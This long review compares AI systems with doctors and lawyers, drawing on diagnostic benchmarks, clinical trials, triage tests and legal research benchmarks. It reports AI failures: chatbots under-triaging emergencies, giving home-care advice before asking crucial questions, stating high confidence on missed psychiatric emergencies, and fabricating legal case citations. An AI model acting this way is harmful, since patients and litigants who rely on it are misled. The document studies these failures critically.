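In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal became intoxicated after drinking hand sanitizer. Nori and colleagues' version required the solver to think of the sanitizer, whereas a full write-up would have mentioned it, or the blood result that points to it, and left the solver to recognize what it meant. o3 alone pursued antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO listed poisons available inside a hospital in the first round and asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. The simulated patient admitted drinking it, a blood test showed raised acetone, and MAI-DxO reached the correct diagnosis at a cost of $795.

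Even in this version, much of the work was already done:

| | What the AI had | What a doctor on the ward would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| The problem | A short summary in clinical language | Notice the change, examine the patient and doubt that withdrawal explains it |
| The sanitizer | A true answer, once it asked | Get an answer from someone who may be confused or ashamed |
| The blood test | The result, once it named the test | Have blood taken, wait, and keep the patient safe meanwhile |

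MAI-DxO's success here is evidence of skill, because asking the right question was the hard part and o3 alone failed to do it. But the simulated patient answered honestly, which made the question much more useful than it might be on a ward. If the patient had denied drinking anything, a doctor might have relied on the smell of alcohol or on a nurse who had noticed an empty bottle. A text interface provides neither clue unless someone has put it in the file.

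### Seventy-six emergency patients

Journal editors choose cases that are puzzling, a problem that the records of ordinary patients avoid. For the last part of their *Science* paper, Brodeur and colleagues used the records of 76 patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They compared o1, an AI model that OpenAI released in December 2024, with two attending physicians (fully qualified hospital doctors) in internal medicine.

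According to the preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024), the team randomly selected patients from those the hospital had admitted to a general ward or intensive care over a two-week period. For each patient, the AI and the two physicians read the record as it stood at three stages and listed up to five possible diagnoses each time. At triage, where a nurse decides how urgently the patient needs a doctor, the record held little more than the nurse's notes and the patient's age, complaint and vital signs. Later it also held examinations, scans and blood results.

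Two other physicians had worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the whole record, including follow-up visits. They graded the lists without knowing who had written them. To hide the source, the team had reduced every list to plain disease names and spelled out the abbreviations. One grader said "can't tell" about the source 84 percent of the time, and the other 94 percent. A list counted as right if it contained the true diagnosis or something very close to it.

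| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 | o1's lead over the physicians' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% | 14 points |
| Emergency doctor's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% | 15 points |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% | 7 points |

o1 was right for nine more patients than Physician 1 at triage, eight more after the emergency doctor's evaluation and two more at admission. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences only at the first two stages. The AI's advantage was therefore largest when little information was available, and against the better physician it almost disappeared once other people had questioned, examined and tested the patient.

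By the time of admission, the record also included the treating doctors' assessment and plan, so o1 and the two physicians were partly checking a colleague's answer. Even at triage, the nurse had entered a presumptive diagnosis. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, thought the press release was too optimistic in saying that AI had beaten doctors at emergency room decisions, because the task was to give a written second opinion. Brodeur and colleagues note that emergency doctors mostly decide who is urgent, who can go home and what to do immediately. The study included only admitted patients, so it could not test the decision to send someone home.

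Two physicians also give only a weak estimate of how the average one would do. At admission they differed by seven patients, more than the AI's lead over the better of them, and neither was an emergency specialist. Wei Xing, a mathematician at the University of Sheffield, added that all the patients came from one elite hospital and that the paper doesn't show which kinds of patient the model got wrong. If its mistakes were concentrated among elderly patients, for example, its average accuracy would overstate how well it performs for them.

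The preprint's title described the model as "superhuman", but the journal version's title did not. The results support the narrower claim that a 2024 model was better than two competent physicians at suggesting diagnoses from a limited written record. Newer models probably do better, so the study is more useful for showing where AI has an advantage than for estimating how large that advantage is today.

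### Ordinary complaints over text chat

Google's AMIE, a language model trained for medical interviews, was the first AI to be prominently tested in conversations about common medical problems. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), actors playing patients typed to AMIE and to a primary care physician in random order, without being told which was which. Specialist physicians and the actors then rated both consultations. The first version used 149 scenarios from Canada, Britain and India. The version that *Nature* published in 2025 compared AMIE with 20 physicians across 159 scenarios. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians', and its ratings were higher on 30 of the specialists' 32 measures and 25 of the actors' 26, which included empathy.

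Few doctors normally work by typing to strangers, and slow typists tend to leave out kind words first. The researchers said their study does not represent usual practice, even in telemedicine. The empathy ratings are therefore weak evidence about doctors who see patients in person. The diagnoses are better evidence, though the format may have lowered the doctors' accuracy too.

A Polish study from September 2026 used newer models and a more realistic mix of illnesses. Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, compared eight physicians with five AI systems on 150 invented primary care cases. They chose the illnesses in proportion to how often Poland's health service recorded them in 2024. A language model played the patient, describing the complaint in a sentence or two and then answering questions from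 a fixed set of facts. The doctors, five specialists and three residents (doctors still in training), each did 30 cases in one session of about six hours, or about 12 minutes per case, without reference books.

One of the five AI systems, Doctorina, is a commercial product built mainly on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The other four were general models given a one-line instruction to pretend to be a doctor. Reviewers judged whether each first-choice diagnosis was right and rated the proposed treatment on a five-step scale from excellent to very poor. The team converted the treatment ratings to a score out of 100.

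| | Right first diagnosis | Treatment score | Treatment poor or very poor | Treatment very poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 83.7 | 7.3% | 1.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 82.4 | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 86.6 | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.7% | 73.2 | 10.7% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% | 62.9 | 20.7% | 11.3% |
| Physicians | 57.0% | 61.2 | 26.3% | 6.0% |

Doctorina led the physicians by 25 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 18 to 33. The doctors were right far more often on these ordinary illnesses than on the journal's puzzles, and the AI's lead was less than half as large. Still, no physician beat Doctorina on the cases they shared. The closest was 6.7 points behind, or two cases in 30.

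Most of the authors work for the company that makes Doctorina, and the reviewers could see which answers came from the AI. The team also ran Doctorina four times but excluded two runs because the head of development said they came from a different version of the software. It used the more complete of the other two for its main results, though this choice made little difference, since the other run also beat the physicians, by 24 points. The results for the general models are more convincing because the company had no stake in them, and all four also diagnosed more accurately than the doctors. But a different group of reviewers graded them, and these reviewers also knew the source of the answers. Moreover, eight recruited doctors working through 30 typed consultations in a day may not represent Polish doctors at their best.

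A correct diagnosis also didn't guarantee good advice in this study. In 23 of 149 cases, Doctorina named the right disease but reviewers rated its plan for tests or treatment below "good". In 14 others, its first diagnosis was wrong but both plans were good. This happens because a correct diagnosis doesn't settle which drug to give, and because different diseases can call for the same first steps. Most of the headline results in this field are diagnostic scores, so they measure the quality of advice less well than they seem to.

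### Where doctors did as well, and where AI advice was bad

Doctors have matched or outperformed AI in some comparisons. The meta-analysis of 83 studies that Emanuel and colleagues set aside found AI level with physicians overall but worse than experts, and it rated 76 percent of the studies at high risk of bias. Nkansah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which language models did worse than physicians on cases drawn from real patients' data, and worse still when they had to gather the facts step by step. Later models seem much better at gathering facts, since o3 was right in 79 percent of Microsoft's cases while requesting all the information itself. But some of the weakness may remain. According to M3 Global Research, a 2026 study by Rao and colleagues found that models tend to settle on a diagnosis too early, when the evidence is still uncertain.

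Doctors keep a clearer advantage in keeping costs down. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a study of 200 cases in which the tests and referrals that models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' choices. Similarly, in Microsoft's test, o3 without the panel spent 2.6 times as much as the doctors. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that when AMIE later interviewed real patients before their appointments, reviewers rated the physicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective than AMIE's.

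Unnecessary tests waste money and also harm patients, because some tests are risky and false alarms lead to more testing. Studies that score answers against a rubric rarely penalize unnecessary tests. But overtesting may be one of the easier faults to fix. Without reducing accuracy, Microsoft's panel cut o3's testing costs by 40 percent, and by more than two-thirds when a separate model tracked the budget.

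Dangerous recommendations are harder to measure, because they are rare and most of these studies didn't look for them. Brodeur and colleagues judged the next test that o1-preview proposed to be unhelpful in only 1.5 percent of the journal's cases, but that figure doesn't show how often the test would have been harmful. The Polish ratings come closer to measuring harm. Reviewers rated the physicians' treatment plans poor or very poor in 26 percent of cases, and those of the best three AI systems in 5 to 7 percent. A patient would have been much less likely to get a bad plan from Claude Opus 5 than from an average physician in this study.

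The choice of AI matters a great deal, though. Gemini's average treatment score was slightly higher than the physicians', but reviewers rated its plans very poor in 11.3 percent of cases, compared with 6.0 percent for the physicians. With only 150 cases, this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, Gemini would give patients very poor advice more often than physicians do, despite its higher average score. The ratings are also only reviewers' opinions of written plans, and don't show how many patients those plans would have injured.

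### Which tasks AI has passed the average doctor at

In an essay, Emanuel and colleagues named five cognitive tasks at which AI rivals or outperforms physicians. The evidence from prepared cases is strongest for listing the possible diagnoses. AI did better than physicians at this with complete write-ups, step-by-step puzzles, emergency records and simulated consultations. The studies tested models from several companies, and in some studies the graders did not know whether an answer came from AI or a physician. AI is almost certainly better at this task than the average generalist working alone, at least when the facts are given in writing. It may not be better than experts in the relevant disease, because few of these studies included them.

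AI is better than doctors at choosing tests that lead to the right diagnosis, but doctors spend less on tests unless developers build cost control into the AI system. In the Polish study, the best 2026 models were much better than the physicians at prescribing treatment, and Gemini was about as good as the physicians. AI is probably ahead on treatment, but this is much less certain than for diagnosis because the evidence comes from one study with eight doctors and unblinded graders.

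AI can also question simulated patients over text chat and reach better diagnoses than doctors using the same chat. These patients answer truthfully, in clear language, and only when asked. It is not yet known whether AI is also better at getting the facts from real patients, who volunteer irrelevant details, misremember dates and sometimes lie. A doctor in the room can also see when a patient is in pain.

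Managing a chronic disease is the fifth task, and none of these comparisons tested it. Each case ends with a diagnosis or a first plan, whereas a patient with diabetes needs someone to adjust the treatment for years and notice when they stop taking it. Prepared cases also include the physical examination only as written findings, and they rarely include a patient with nothing wrong. They cannot show whether a patient would understand and follow the advice, so a good plan would earn full marks in all of these studies even if the patient would ignore it.

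## Medical AI in the hands of patients and clinics

Real patients have to describe the problem themselves, and the AI has to ask about whatever they leave out. The patients then have to understand its advice and act on it, and even then the treatment may not work. A better model improves only some of these steps.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the decisive fact comes out in 80 percent of conversations, that the AI then gives the right advice 95 percent of the time, that 80 percent of patients understand the advice, and that 75 percent of those act on it. Then 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 46 percent, end up doing the right thing. A model that never erred would raise this only to 48 percent, while getting the decisive fact out in 95 percent of conversations would raise it to 54 percent. Doctors' patients also forget symptoms and ignore advice, so these losses don't necessarily favor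 doctors, but they mean that an AI's lead on prepared cases may not hold with real patients.

### Lay people with a chatbot

The best-known measurement of this loss is a randomized study from Oxford that Bean, Payne and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They wrote scenarios about ten medical conditions and asked 1,298 members of the public to work out what was wrong and what to do. Some participants had help from an AI model, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The models were GPT-4o, Command R+ and Llama 3, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

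*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which models given medical scenarios directly named the right condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models named it in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action about 44 percent of the time. The control group, which did not use the models, did no worse.

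The models clearly had the medical knowledge, so most of the loss in performance happened in the conversation. The researchers read 30 of the chats. Nature Asia (2026) reports that participants often gave the models incomplete or wrong information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or wrong information in return. Thirty chats are enough to show that both participants and models made mistakes, but not whose mistakes lowered performance more.

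The participants were also acting out a script. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a scenario can include, and has a better reason to read the answer carefully. But a person in pain may type less and give up sooner.

The models are also old. The University of Oxford (2026) announced the results with the verdict that "AI just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician", but the study can't establish that for the models of late 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated it with newer ones. If the trouble was that the models asked poor questions, newer models may have reduced it. If people mostly misread good answers, the problem may be about as bad as before.

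*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test. In the Google Health app, 802 American adults held 866 conversations to prepare for a medical appointment. Some used an AI agent that followed a structured workflow, and others used a chatbot built on the same model with minimal instructions. Patients preferred the structured agent, as did clinicians who did not know which version they were rating, so the design of the conversation mattered even when the model stayed the same. But the study had no group without AI, and it left health outcomes to future work.

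### What the chatbot asks and what the patient takes in

In July 2026, Hua and colleagues sent four vague opening messages from invented patients to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Nine of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any question. One patient wrote only "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning." This patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. None of the three models asked this patient about chronic illness or regular medicines. A patient who stopped reading at the advice about toast and bananas might go to bed without seeking care.

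The team then told the models to ask the most important questions first and finish with a summary the patient could read to a clinician. None of the 12 first replies now opened with home-care advice, and 10 of the 12 conversations included a summary, up from none. Still, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines in its first reply.

The researchers chose the four cases in this demonstration to expose the problem, so the results can't be used to estimate a failure rate. The exception was the case in which the patient wrote "chest hurt", where all three models started with warnings and questions. Their answers were careless mainly when the complaint sounded harmless, which is also when a patient is least likely to keep typing.

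A long reply can leave the patient unsure what to do even if everything in it is correct. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of advice on when to seek care, gives the example of a chatbot's reply about dizziness. The reply contained self-care tips, a list of circumstances that would call for urgent care, and a request for more information, but it left the patient to decide whether to seek care. Many people use chatbots to help with this decision. In a 2026 poll that *CARE-Bench* cites, 32 percent of American adults had asked a chatbot about health in the past year, and 41 percent of those (about 13 percent of all adults) said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

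Laypeople also seem to have trouble telling better answers from worse ones. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, while the laypeople rated them all about equally well. With ChatGPT, the answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete were harder for the laypeople to understand. Fifteen raters are very few, but if the pattern holds, a developer who adds detail to score well on a rubric could make the advice less useful. Tan and colleagues likewise found no significant correlation between clinicians' ratings and patients'.

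### Judging how urgent a problem is

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, and soon reported about 40 million daily users. The first independent safety test came within weeks. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 cases and ran each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race or whether a relative played down the symptoms. In more than half of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the emergency department. It also sent 64.8 percent of the patients who could have stayed at home to a doctor or hospital, according to *CARE-Bench*. Its suicide crisis line alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when a user described a specific plan.

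ChatGPT Health's widely reported 51.6 percent error rate for emergencies rests on very few cases. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) found that the emergency department was the only acceptable answer in just four of the 60 cases, two about asthma and two about ketoacidosis. Each case had 16 versions, and ChatGPT Health got 33 of the 64 answers wrong. It underrated asthma in 28 of 32 answers and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32, so the combined rate doesn't reflect its performance on either condition. A physician who audited part of the new study doubted that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, needed the emergency department at all.

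Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave the same four cases to six newer models in several formats.

| Format | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|
| Original wording, model must pick one of four letters | 17% |
| Patient-style wording, model must pick one of four letters | 21% |
| Patient-style wording, model answers freely | 50% |

For every free-form answer that counted as too low, the scorers had classed the advice as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". Most of these answers actually told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department under certain conditions. The four-letter scale had no option for such advice. The models may also have given different advice in different formats, so the scoring may not explain the whole gap.

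The 51.6 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, but the retest doesn't show that they are safe either. In 60 percent of the free answers, the right action depended on something the patient still had to check or report, such as a blood glucose reading. That advice is sensible for someone who has a meter and reads to the end, but nobody has tested how many real patients carry out the check. The studies also didn't give the same cases to professionals, such as nurses on a telephone advice line, so they can't show whether chatbots do better or worse.

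Chatbots can judge urgency well when the user describes the situation in great detail. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used messages with a median length of 564 words, far longer than most people would type in a crisis. The 15 chatbots together gave more than 1,600 answers across all levels of urgency and rated only 23 emergencies too low. But they reported high confidence in all 23, as they did in nearly all their answers, so a user would have had no warning.

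### Ten thousand appointments in Sichuan

A chatbot can also influence care by changing what patients say to their doctors. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on this effect at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025. The researchers randomly chose 117 of the hospital's 179 outpatient doctors. For each online booking with one of these doctors, they randomly decided whether the patient got a link to a health chatbot. This produced 11,666 completed visits, half of them with access. The remaining doctors saw no patients with access, so the researchers could check whether the chatbot also changed how doctors treated patients without it.

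Patients mostly described symptoms and asked what was wrong. They brought up medication in 11 percent of their messages, but the chatbot discussed it in 59 percent of its replies. It attached a warning to 70 percent of its mentions of ordinary drugs, 88 percent for antibiotics and 91 percent for traditional Chinese medicine. When it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5 percent of the time.

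The doctors' decisions moved in the same direction. Access to the chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87 percent, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23 percent. Total spending did not change significantly.

Those averages include many patients who ignored the link, since only 17.1 percent used the chatbot. If access had no effect on the rest, prescriptions fell by about 27 points among users (4.6 / 0.171) and tests rose by about 16 points (2.7 / 0.171). These are very large effects for a short chat before a nine-minute appointment, though the patients who chose to use the chatbot may have been unusually ready to act on it. Nearly all the change came from doctors who said they were open to what patients learn elsewhere. These doctors treated their other patients as before, and the effect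 on their practice disappeared when the experiment ended.

Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbot's tendency to warn about drugs and encourage tests to developers' fear of liability, since a developer can be blamed for a harmful drug but not for an unnecessary test. When the team sent the same opening messages to six well-known models, the share of drug mentions without a warning ranged from 10 to 56 percent, while the share for tests was always above 90 percent. A more innocent explanation is that this advice is reasonable when a doctor will see the patient the next day, but if the medical evidence alone determined the advice, the models should have agreed more about drugs.

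Comparing the average performance of chatbots and doctors misses the effect of consistent bias. A popular chatbot can push millions of patients in the same direction at once, whereas doctors' biases differ, and another doctor may undo what the first one did.

It is unclear whether the patients in Sichuan were better off. Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe antibiotics, so some of the prescriptions that patients didn't receive were probably unnecessary. Patients with access to AI were 1.2 percentage points less likely to come back within two weeks, but this result is statistically fragile, and patients who feel reassured may stay home even if they are still ill. In surveys, patients with access were less satisfied with their visit and less willing to follow the doctor's advice, though only 13 percent of patients responded. The doctors said patients who had used AI described their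 symptoms more clearly but complied less.

### Better records and the same treatment failure in Kenya

The best evidence on health outcomes comes from clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and work largely on their own. AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o, reads their notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal with suggestions. An earlier study of 39,849 visits, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, according to Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*.

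A randomized trial then tested whether the tool helped patients. In 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and telephoned their patients 3 and 14 days after the visit (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with the same symptoms, a missed diagnosis or death.

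| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analyzed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospital admissions and deaths | 14 | 17 |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with AI and 24 saw one without. The team's best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

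Documentation clearly improved. A panel of family physicians rated the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans from 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with AI for both. The tool cost 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

### Why process and outcome can part

Several things could explain why better diagnoses and plans did not visibly reduce treatment failure in Kenya, and they have different implications for AI's lead over professionals.

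Care may have improved less than the records indicate. Clinical officers could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so some of what the panel graded may have been the AI's own writing. Agweyu and colleagues found little difference in the specific actions they looked at. Among patients with a high fever, 76 percent got antibiotics with AI and 79 percent without. Diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure were also about the same in both groups.

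The trial was also so small that it could easily have missed a modest benefit that would matter a great deal across a whole country. The team planned it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2 to 1 percent. By the same method as the earlier non-inferiority calculation, an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 2 to 1.5 percent requires about 10,800 patients per group. Applying the team's factor of 1.5 for patients who share a clinical officer brings the total for both groups to about 32,000.

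For many complaints, it hardly matters what the clinician does. About 60 percent of the patients had a fever or an infection, and in the group without AI, 98 percent had no treatment failure. Perfect advice could have helped at most 2 in 100 on this measure. Some benefits also take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who says the tool made her listen to an infant's chest. She heard signs of a heart defect that she says she would otherwise have missed. The child got medication and may need surgery. Finding such a defect could change a patient's life without affecting the 14-day failure rate.

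Finally, people may not follow the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 92 percent safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but the clinical officers fully followed only 19.5 percent. Patients then had to buy and take the drugs.

If the trial missed a benefit mainly because it was too small or too short, a larger and longer one should find it. If most patients would have recovered anyway, AI could be far better than the average clinician at these cases and still do little for health. AI would then help sicker patients more, because their health depends more on good decisions, but errors would also harm them more. The trial, which tested a 2024 model, can't show which explanation is right, but it does make a large short-term benefit from this tool unlikely.

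### Real patients in American urgent care

Two American studies compared AI with doctors on real urgent-care patients, and both selected those patients carefully. In the first, Zeltzer and colleagues (2025) examined 461 online visits at a Los Angeles health system that uses K Health software. The AI questioned each patient by chat and recommended a diagnosis and treatment, and a physician then made the decision. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77 percent of visits and the physicians' decisions optimal in 67 percent. They rated the AI's recommendations better in 21 percent of visits, the physicians' decisions better in 11 percent, and the two equal in the rest.

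The study covered only five groups of complaints, such as respiratory and urinary symptoms. It left out visits with incomplete records and visits where the AI was not confident enough to make a recommendation. The result therefore applies to easy, common complaints where the AI was confident. This limits the comparison with doctors, who can't skip the hard cases, but a clinic could use the same rule and let AI advise only when it is confident. The reviewers also knew which recommendations came from the AI, K Health paid for the study, and nobody recorded whether the physicians had looked at the AI's advice before deciding.

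The second was *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, in which Google's AMIE interviewed 100 patients of a Boston clinic by text up to five days before their appointments. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. Patients had to use a computer rather than a phone. A physician watched every conversation live and never had to stop one, but clarified or corrected something on three occasions.

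AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and listed it first for 55. Graders who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and the safety of its plans about the same as the doctors'. The doctors had the advantage of seeing the patient, but they could also read AMIE's conversation and list beforehand. Some of the agreement may come from doctors accepting AMIE's suggestion, since no test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the patients. The study shows that AMIE can question screened patients safely under supervision, but without a comparison group that didn't use AI, it does not show whether patients ended up healthier.

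### Insulin dosing by smart speaker

Automated advice has improved a result that matters to patients in at least one narrow task. People with type 2 diabetes who start long-acting insulin have to raise the dose in small steps until their morning blood sugar is in range, and many stay on too low a dose for months because nobody adjusts it. In a 2023 trial at Stanford, Nayak and colleagues gave 16 such patients a smart speaker that asked every day about their blood sugar and insulin use, then told them what dose to take, following rules their clinician had chosen. Another 16 received usual care.

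After eight weeks, 13 of the 16 patients with the speaker had their blood sugar under control, compared with 4 of the 16 in usual care. The median time to reach the right dose was 15 days with the speaker and more than 56 days without it. Patients with the speaker also took their insulin more reliably. The difference in blood sugar control is unlikely to be due to chance, but with 32 patients, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Blood sugar is also a stand-in for the blindness and kidney failure that patients want to avoid.

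The speaker was far less capable than GPT-4o and had no medical knowledge beyond its dosing rules. It succeeded because the task avoided most of the losses described above. The patient reported a number instead of describing their condition, the system always asked for it, and the advice was a single dose. If a dose was wrong, the next morning's reading showed it and the system could correct it. The usual alternative, waiting for the next appointment, was also weak.

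The evidence so far supports automated medical advice when a clinician has already made the diagnosis and set the limits, and the patient can measure the result and report it often. Support is weaker for letting AI question patients whom staff have screened for emergencies and whom a professional will see soon afterwards, and for letting it recommend treatment for a few common complaints when its confidence is high. For a person at home with an unexplained symptom and nobody to check the answer, no trial has yet shown that a chatbot's advice leads to better health than what the person would otherwise do, whether that is seeing a doctor, searching the web or waiting to see if the symptom passes.

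## AI against lawyers, and in the hands of people without one

Explaining the law to a client or drafting a document resembles a doctor's work, but lawyers also face opponents who are trying to make their clients lose, which has no equivalent in medicine. Nearly all tests of AI against lawyers leave out the opponent, which makes them easier to grade but less useful for predicting what would happen in a dispute.

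### Documents and contracts

In February 2025, Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, published a broad comparison of legal AI products with lawyers. Major law firms supplied seven kinds of task, and the legal services company Cognia provided the lawyers for the human baseline (Artificial Lawyer, *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025). Software graded each answer against a reference answer, with the source hidden. The legal AI product Harvey was tested on six of the seven kinds of task and did best overall. The scores come from Vals AI's *Harvey Assistant* (2025).

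| Task | Harvey | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about documents | 94.8% | 70.1% |
| Analyzing court transcripts | 77.8% | 53.7% |
| Summarizing documents | 72.1% | 50.3% |
| Extracting data | 75.1% | 71.1% |
| Drawing up chronologies | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Marking changes to a contract | 65.0% | 79.7% |

The lawyers also did better on the seventh task, research in the US securities regulator's database of company filings, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*.

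Harvey's biggest leads were on tasks where the answer was already in a document provided. Marking up a contract also requires deciding which changes would help the client, and the lawyers won on that task by nearly 15 points. Focusing on the best product also makes AI look a little better, because the average for all participating products was slightly below the lawyers' score on data extraction and about 4 points below it on chronologies.

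### Two hundred research questions

Vals AI tested legal research separately because lawyers worry most about AI's mistakes there. Legal research means finding what the law is and which statutes and cases support the answer. For *VLAIR* (2025), large law firms contributed 200 questions about US law, with reference answers. Three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT answered them in July 2025. One American firm provided lawyers experienced in research, who had two weeks to answer the questions and could use any tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the anonymized answers.

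Accuracy counted for 50 percent of the score, authoritativeness for 40 percent, and appropriateness for 10 percent. Authoritativeness meant whether the answer cited valid and relevant sources, and appropriateness meant whether a lawyer could pass the answer on without changes. The AI products scored 74 to 78 percent and the lawyers 69 percent. Every product beat the lawyers on all three criteria, so every product would have outscored the lawyers under any weighting.

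Vals AI also reports that AI did better on 75 percent of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that lawyers led by an average of 9 points where they did better. These margins can't be for the average product. An AI with those margins would lead by 21 points overall (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), but the headline scores differ by only 5 to 9 points. The margins might be for the best product on each question, but a client could not have known in advance which product that would be.

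The lawyers wrote shorter answers, and Vals AI thinks they lost points by omitting things the reference answers included. Graders gave them fewer zeros than they gave the AI products, which sometimes returned nothing or couldn't find the right document. The lawyers also did better on four of the ten types of question. Scores on the 14 questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction were 14 points lower on average, and only ChatGPT did as well on them as on the rest.

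The market leaders are missing from the results. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in, and vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, according to LawSites' *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Vals AI lets any vendor withdraw at that stage, which biases the published scores upward if vendors with poor results are more likely to leave. Such withdrawals probably don't explain AI's lead, because ChatGPT, a general product open to anyone, also beat the lawyers. A bigger reason for caution is that all the lawyers came from one firm and could not ask the follow-up questions they would ask a client.

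### Answers that are nearly right

Readers can't tell from a score of 78 percent whether the missing 22 percent ruined the answer. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later Vals AI project, applied a stricter rule, counting an answer as correct only if it includes every point that the lawyers who wrote the question considered necessary and its sources check out. The team gave 413 questions to 13 models released between February and June 2026, which could search the web and court decisions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, got 42.9 percent of the questions completely right, though it earned 85 percent of the available points.

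Newer models do better. As of August 2026, Claude Opus 5 was completely right on 55.3 percent of questions and earned 90.6 percent of the points on the test's public leaderboard, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026).

The two scores are so far apart because the questions average 9.4 required points each. If an AI got each point right 90.6 percent of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get every point right in about 40 percent of its answers (0.906^9.4). Claude Opus 5 did better than that, probably because its mistakes tend to cluster in the same answers.

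No lawyers took this test, but the same arithmetic would apply to them. A lawyer who got each point right 95 percent of the time would answer only 62 percent of the questions completely correctly. So 55 percent doesn't show that AI is worse than the average lawyer, and the 2025 study suggests that it isn't. But someone who acts on the best model's answer without checking it has nearly an even chance of missing something an experienced lawyer considers essential.

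On average, the 13 models answered 44 percent of health law questions completely right, but only 15 percent of those on family law, where many people have no lawyer. Every model did worse when it had to reconcile conflicting authorities, such as courts that disagree. Without search tools, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 42.9 to 8.7 percent, so a person who asks a chatbot that doesn't look anything up may get much worse advice than these tests imply.

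### Invented citations

Language models sometimes "hallucinate", meaning they produce false statements that look like facts. In law, the best-known examples are citations of cases that don't exist. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan penalized two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. According to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material that AI fabricated. In most of those cases, the person responsible had no lawyer.

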